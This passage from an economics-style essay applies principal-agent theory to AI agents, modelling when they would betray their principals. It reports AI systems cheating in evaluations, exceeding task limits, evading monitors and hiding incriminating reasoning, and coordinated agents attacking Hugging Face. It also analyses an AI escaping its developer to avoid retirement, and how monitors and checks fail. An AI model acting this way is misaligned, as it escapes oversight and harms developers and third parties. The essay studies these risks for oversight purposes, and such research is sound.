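The directors accepted a steady loss to reduce the risk of a larger one. Their experience is evidence that agents don't always ruin their principals when the courts can't reach them. But the arrangement worked because employees wanted something they would lose if dismissed, and a superhuman agent that could trade just as well without the company would lose nothing by leaving.

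### How a longer life changes the decision

A discount factor can reflect the risk of dying or being replaced as well as impatience, so an agent that expects to live longer has reason to discount the future less. An otherwise perfectly patient agent with a 10% chance each year of dying or being replaced would use an annual factor of 0.9. With a 1% chance, the factor would be 0.99.

Suppose loyalty is worth 1 a year. V is then 10 at a factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. The effect on betrayal depends on whether the prize and the punishment also last:

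| Case | V | G | P | Betrays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 0.9, single gain of 100 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 0.70 |
| Factor 0.99, single gain of 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.00 (never) |
| Factor 0.9, gain of 10 a year | 10 | 100 | 200 | 0.70 |
| Factor 0.99, gain of 10 a year | 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Factor 0.99, gain of 10 a year, punishment of 20 a year | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.70 |

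A long-lived agent won't give up a good position for a single haul of money, because the position is worth at least as much. But a throne or a permanent share of the world's income is worth ten times as much to the long-lived agent as to the short-lived one, so the long-lived agent will accept a much lower chance of success. If the punishment also lasts, the chance of success it requires returns to 0.70.

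Longevity therefore makes an agent safer when the prize is temporary, but more dangerous when the prize is permanent and the punishment is temporary, such as a fine. Switching off an AI agent is a lasting punishment, but the agent loses only what it would otherwise have had, which is little if its developer was about to replace it.

The worst case is an agent that will soon be gone if it stays loyal but could last indefinitely if it escaped. If it uses a factor of 0.9 for loyalty and 0.99 for the gains from betrayal, with V = 10, G = 1,000 and P = 200, it betrays once q exceeds 0.175. Few human agents have faced this choice, since an executive who robs his firm just before retiring doesn't live longer as a result. An AI agent that expected its developer to retire it might face it, provided it cared about continuing to run or about some goal that required it to.

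Human evidence on time horizons covers a much narrower range. *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem* (Dechow and Sloan, 1991) found that chief executives in industries where research and development matters spent less on it in their final years in office, though the effect was weaker for those who owned more of the company's shares. Cutting research raises profits now and may lower them after the executive has left. This fits the idea that agents care less about their principals' future when they won't share in it. But the study compares people a few years from leaving with people perhaps ten or twenty years from leaving, so it gives no evidence about an agent that expects to last for centuries.

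Royal heirs provide better evidence about patience. An heir gains the throne when the ruler dies, so he has a motive to remove the ruler early. Kokkonen and Sundell explain that a son can usually wait, because he is much younger than his father and can expect many years on the throne, whereas a brother of about the ruler's age has less time to wait. This may partly explain why monarchs were deposed so much less often under primogeniture than where the eldest brother inherited, though brothers were also more likely to be experienced rivals with their own supporters.

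An AI agent that does not age could wait longer for power than any prince. If it expected people to hand it more power each decade, it would have little reason to risk a coup. Its principals would be safe from violence while it waited, but their descendants could still lose control.

### What long-lived organisations show

An agent that doesn't die can also keep saving. At 2% a year, savings grow to about 2.2 times their original size over 40 years and to about 2,755 times over 400 years. Families could in principle save for as long, but death usually divides their fortunes. If two heirs split the money every 40 years, each heir in the tenth generation gets about 2.7 times the original sum.

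Growth alone wouldn't give an ageless agent a larger share of the world's wealth. If the whole economy also grew at 2%, total wealth would also be 2,755 times larger, and the agent's share would be unchanged. Its share would rise only if it saved more of its income than others did or earned a higher return.

The medieval Church never died, so a lord whose tenant gave land to it lost the payments he would have collected whenever a tenant died. In 1279 Edward I of England banned such gifts, although the Crown later granted exemptions. In the 1530s Henry VIII went much further, closing the monasteries and taking their land. The monasteries had accumulated land for centuries, but they still couldn't resist a king with an army.

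The East India Company, founded as a trading company in 1600, had an army and governed much of India by the early nineteenth century. Parliament gradually brought it under control, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. The company's power in Asia didn't prevent this, partly because its directors and shareholders lived in Britain and had to obey British law. An AI agent might have no owners or managers who are subject to a government's laws in this way.

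The company's early investors trusted their agents only for a limited time. As Jennings (2025) explains, before 1657 the company raised money in stocks with fixed expiry dates. At the end of each term, it paid out what the stock was worth, and the directors had to persuade investors to trust them with fresh capital. This limited shareholders' exposure to misconduct by the directors. After 1657 the capital stayed in the company permanently. People could give AI agents authority that expires in the same way, but this only works if they can still take back what they handed over.

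These organisations show that an institution can last for centuries and remain under the control of the society around it. They show much less about ageless decision-makers, because mortal people make an organisation's decisions. The executives Dechow and Sloan studied ran companies with no fixed lifespan, yet they seem to have planned around their own departures.

### Legal proposals for AI agents

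Lawyers have been discussing how to bind artificial agents for more than thirty years. Kolt cites a 1992 article in which Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could be a legal person. Others have since asked whether software can make binding contracts, and whether companies should be liable for their algorithms much as they are for their employees. Under the common law of agency, an agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and subject to her control. This definition fits software awkwardly, because software can't consent in any ordinary sense and may be hard to control.

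Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work on AI agents, so he proposes new technical and legal infrastructure based on inclusivity, visibility and liability. Agents should serve interests beyond those of their users, people should be able to see what agents do, and somebody should be responsible when an agent causes harm.

Visibility would lower q, because an agent is less likely to get away with something that people can see. Liability would mostly affect developers and users, who do have property and reputations to lose. It would give them a reason to test their agents and keep them away from dangerous tasks, even if the agents had no fear of punishment.

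Liability can't take more than the liable party owns, a limit that also applies to human companies. Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 billion. A $50 million precaution would remove the risk, and it is worth buying because the expected damage is $100 million. But the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million, and it saves money by doing nothing. Requiring insurance could help with damage of this size, but a claim for damages wouldn't help after an AI takeover, when there might be no court to hear it.

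Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, which leaves out many things that could happen. In their example, someone rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because nobody told it not to. A human worker with the same instructions walks around the vase because she knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and that she would feel guilty about breaking it.

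Courts and customs therefore fill in the missing terms of contracts as well as punishing people who break them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think developers can solve the problem of missing terms by writing a community's norms into the machine, because the right action depends on too many details. Breaking the vase might be acceptable if the boxes contained urgent medical supplies, but perhaps not if the patients considered the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to predict what a community would condemn and count that condemnation against an action.

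External penalties seem hard to transfer to AI, but they think a built-in cost could play the part that guilt and shame play in people. Unlike the expected punishment from a court, this cost wouldn't shrink as the agent got better at escaping. Suppose an agent with G = 100, P = 200 and V = 10 also bears an internal cost of 90 whenever it betrays, whether or not anyone finds out. The chance of escape above which it betrays rises from 0.70 to 1.00, so it never betrays.

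The penalty has to depend on what people would think if they knew the facts, since an agent that minded only actual condemnation could avoid it by hiding what it had done. Developers would also have to build the penalty in correctly and stop the agent from removing it. The proposal therefore relies on at least a partial solution to the alignment problem, and can't serve as an independent safeguard if there is none.

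Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider a powerful AI that resists having its goals corrected. They suggest that people might have to "buy out" the AI by giving it an incentive to accept a new reward function, just as a person who wants to change a contract often has to pay the other party to agree. The offer would work only if the AI expected people to keep their side of the bargain, and an AI system today has no standing to sue them if they don't.

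## What AI agents show so far

Researchers can compare AI agents of different ability in exactly the same position, which shareholders have little reason to do with their managers. They can set one agent the same task hundreds of times, wiping its memory between attempts, and then give the task to a more capable agent. The agents have no families, careers or property to complicate the comparison. Some can also do things that very few people can. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step.

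### Small agents that changed abruptly

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers trained simple agents in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Each agent learned to maximise a score, and the researchers wrote nine scores that each differed somewhat from what they wanted. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

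In one traffic simulation, the researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents steered a car from the slip road onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents kept the car stopped on the slip road. The motorway traffic sped up, so the score rose, but the average journey became longer because the stopped car never finished its journey.

More capable agents produced worse results for the principal under five of the nine scores, and the change was sudden under four of those five. In these cases the mine owner would have a reason to keep his old employee. Studies of human managers offer only weak evidence of this outcome. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends wouldn't catch every such case. Someone who had tested only the smaller agents would have missed the kind of jump that King and Zeng's bound leaves out.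 The agents weren't hiding anything or waiting for an opportunity, so behaviour can change abruptly without a treacherous turn.

The type of mistake in the score seems to have mattered. Results got worse in one of the four cases where the researchers had included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, and in four of the five where they had measured the wrong thing or only part of the road network. Nine cases are too few to prove much, but the pattern resembles the bonus contract, in which an action the principal had overlooked did far more harm than a change in the probabilities. Results got worse in five of the nine cases overall, but this is not an estimate of how often developers make such mistakes, because the researchers wrote the faulty scores on purpose.

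### Systematic and erratic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They asked models the same question at least 30 times. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time makes a systematic error, while one that keeps changing its answer makes an erratic error. The researchers split the total into these two parts:

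error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely erratic.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. The erratic share rose with the length of the model's reasoning, partly because models reason longer about harder questions. But even among a model's attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more erratic, though about as accurate.

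Size had a less consistent effect. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were less erratic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the erratic share of the error stayed the same or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. They also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models made smaller errors overall, but their systematic error fell faster than their erratic error.

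A larger share of a model's error can be erratic even if the model is no less reliable than another. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.20 is erratic, and a larger one has an error of 0.20, of which 0.14 is erratic. The larger model's erratic share is higher (70% rather than 50%), but its erratic error is lower.

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would be good news for people who fear a takeover, but their measure can't distinguish an accident from a rare, deliberate betrayal. Suppose an agent betrays its principal in a proportion p of identical runs, and score each betrayal as 1 and each loyal run as 0. The average error is p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p(1 − p). The erratic share is therefore

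p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

An agent that betrays its principal in one run out of ten would count as 90% erratic, even if it planned every betrayal carefully.

Most of the errors in the study also have little to do with agency loss. A perfectly loyal agent of the same ability would get the same physics questions wrong. Hägele and colleagues add that their tasks had well-specified goals. They expect that if developers train a model on a badly chosen goal, the resulting systematic error will dominate as the model's other errors shrink. Pan and colleagues studied badly chosen goals, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

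Principals can reduce erratic errors by averaging several of an agent's answers. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but a company can't average 30 attempts to transfer its money, because the first attempt may already have sent it to the wrong account.

### Five models on one test

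The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has compared several recent models on the same test. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, models had to find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated computer network. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model broke the rules or went outside the task's limits, whether or not it succeeded. Nobody had told the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

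| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks that how developers train a model matters a great deal. This finding is the nearest AI equivalent to Hanson's remark that smarter agents don't seem to be worse agents.

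The test could easily have missed a moderate trend. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 17%. If the other models had about as many runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models are small enough to be chance. All five models are also recent and highly capable, so the comparison has a restricted range, much like a study of chief executives. The range is easier to widen here because AISI could add much weaker models to the test, although it can't add models that haven't been built yet.

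AISI used another language model to look for cheating and treats the results as lower bounds, because this monitor may miss some cases. Detected cheating could therefore stay flat while actual cheating rises, just as convictions can fall among accountants who steal more but get caught less. Asking the models doesn't solve this problem, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

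Even if the true rate of cheating is flat, AISI warns that the harm could grow, because a more capable model may find more damaging ways to cheat. Hanson could reply that the benefits would grow too.

### Two tests that disagree about Astra

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is more capable and better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. When OpenAI tested the models on difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its assigned limits 48.2% of the time and Astra never did, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

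However, AISI reported on 28 September that in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra to avoid the kind of violation that OpenAI's own test measures, and that this training didn't carry over to AISI's simulation. A week after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and how the test of limits related to the training. It added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The models may sometimes detect that they are being tested, which could make them behave better in some tests than in others.

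Greater ability can also lead an agent to complete more attacks without making it more willing to attack. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 20% of runs, but the weaker one completes a quarter of its attempts and the abler one completes all of them. The principal would suffer attacks in 5% of runs with the weaker model and 20% with the abler one. A test that counted attempts and successes separately would show whether greater ability had changed how often the agent attempts attacks or only how often it succeeds.

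The fall in flags is hard to interpret for a similar reason. OpenAI says Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI takes this trend seriously, but says the evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection. Astra may well misbehave less than Sol, but if it also leaves fewer signs when it does misbehave, the improvement is smaller than the fall in flags suggests.

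OpenAI's figures also compare only two models, so nobody can tell a trend from a peculiarity of one of them.

### Incidents outside the simulations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been in contact, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

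If 1,200 agents had each cheated independently at the 12.6% rate that AISI measured for Sol, about 150 would have cheated, and the chance of 700 doing so would have been practically zero. This comparison is rough because the agents at OpenAI faced different tasks, which may have tempted more of them to cheat. But the investigators found that the agents had coordinated the attack. The incident is therefore direct evidence against Hanson's assumption that AI agents fail independently, which he relies on when he argues that the economy could absorb occasional coups in separate ventures.

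AISI had a smaller incident in its own cyber tests. Agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread over 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Sol had broken the rules more often than Mythos Preview in the July cheating test, but the two tests used different Mythos models and different tasks, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's models got worse.

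The agents may also have had poor instructions. OpenAI notes that AISI gave them internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it, which AISI regards as a possible contributing cause. A human contractor would probably have known not to interfere with strangers' computers. The missing instruction is like the unmentioned vase in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, and it makes disloyalty hard to tell from a misunderstanding. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyber filters to measure what the model could do, so Sol's figure doesn't predict how often customers would see such behaviour.

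The number of known incidents depends on how hard people look for them. After four incidents involving its models, Anthropic searched its records for signs that a model had reached the internet during tests, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that this search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is somewhat reassuring about incidents of this kind, but it can't rule out misbehaviour that needed no internet connection.

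If companies ran ten times as many agents next year and became twice as likely to detect each incident, reported incidents would increase twentyfold with no change in the agents' behaviour. To calculate an incident rate, researchers need to know how many runs took place and how carefully they were checked. METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. AISI published an investigation of its own incident in October.

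The records may not be accurate either. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR's investigators examined were spoofed. Historians also deal with forged documents, but an economist studying managers can usually check the managers' claims against bank records and witnesses.

### What never varies among AI agents

Data about AI agents is valuable because of how they differ from human agents, but AI agents also resemble one another. A few companies train most of the leading models, using similar methods and largely text that people wrote. Every AI agent so far has also run in conditions where people could inspect its work and switch it off. When AISI received an alert about its agents, for example, it stopped every run within an hour.

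AI agents therefore face shutdown roughly as the economist's 400 human agents faced prison. Because all of them face it, comparing them can't show how much it restrains them. Researchers can vary lesser safeguards, as AISI did when it switched off OpenAI's filters, and they can make an agent believe nobody is watching. But they can't safely give an agent the power to resist shutdown to see what it does.

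There is also little evidence of how AI agents behave over long lives or with private wealth, because most of today's data come from agents that exist for a single test. This may begin to change with products such as OpenAI's dots, always-on agents based on Astra that the company added to its system card in late September. But nobody will have 50 years of data on them until the 2070s.

Unlike historians, AI developers can extend their data by building a slightly more capable agent and testing it. If losses rise gradually with capability, each test will improve the next prediction. But if losses jump, as in Pan and colleagues' simulations, the first evidence may come from an agent that is already past the threshold. This does no harm in a traffic simulation, but it could do serious harm if the agent has access to real computers.

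### AI systems as principals

An AI system can also delegate work to other AI systems, typically by dividing a task into parts, giving each part to another model, and combining the results. Rauba and colleagues argue that the supervising model faces the same problems as the mine owner. It may not see the information another model used, can't tell that model's goal from its internal numbers, and may receive only a selective account of its reasoning. Older research on groups of AI agents could ignore these problems because it assumed all the agents had the same goal.

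Economists distinguish hidden information, such as an agent's real abilities and aims, from hidden action, such as how hard the agent works once hired. Rauba and colleagues recommend different remedies for each. A supervisor could use stricter tests to find out which AI agents only appear to be aligned, and could address hidden action by monitoring agents and giving them feedback on their results. Rauba and colleagues argue for this approach but do not measure how well it works.

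Carlier and Davidson found that the economic literature has few models of a principal less capable than its agent. Experiments with AI principals could fill part of this gap. A researcher could have a weak model supervise a strong one, then switch to a stronger supervisor while keeping the agent and the task the same. This would separate the effect of the ability gap from the effect of the agent's own ability, which isn't possible with the records of child kings. However, humans might not make the same mistakes as a weak model.

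Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, are less confident that the theory fits. They point out that agents based on language models can't consent to a relationship as an employee does, and may behave differently when someone rewords a request or adds irrelevant information. To use incentives, a principal has to know what motivates the agent or assume that it responds to the same incentives as humans. A $100 bonus is little use if the agent's response to it changes from one day to the next. Hägele and colleagues' results support this concern, at least for long and difficult tasks. Monitoring doesn't depend on the agent's motives in the same way, but it requires someone who can do the checking.

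### Can people keep checking?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking agents' work will become the main limit on what people can safely delegate. In their model, automating work keeps getting cheaper as computing power grows, while the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore grows. For example, if people can check 1,000 tasks a day, they can check half the work when agents do 2,000 tasks, but only 0.5% when agents do 200,000.

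Companies would still have a reason to use the unchecked work, because they would get the profits while other people bore much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also expect there to be fewer human experts. Junior employees learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, and AI agents are taking over the routine work. Senior experts help train their own replacements by turning what they know into data.

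An employer who can punish cheating doesn't need to check every task. But if she checks one task in 100, she can deter an agent that gains 1 from cheating only if it expects to lose more than 99 when caught. A penalty that large may be possible for an employee with a career and a house to lose, but it is much harder to impose on an agent that owns nothing and will disappear at the end of the task. She could still use random checks to estimate how often the agent cheats, provided she can recognise cheating.

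The model is theoretical, and human checking capacity isn't strictly fixed. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in better tools and training for the people who check. Developers already use AI systems for much of the checking. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic, which would take one person nearly 400 years of full-time work at five minutes per transcript. OpenAI now monitors Astra automatically whenever it uses tools, and alerts people who can stop it.

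Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the checker may have the same blind spots as the agent. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models grow more capable. If two monitors each miss 5% of violations, together they would miss only 0.25% if their errors were independent, but still 5% if they made the same mistakes.
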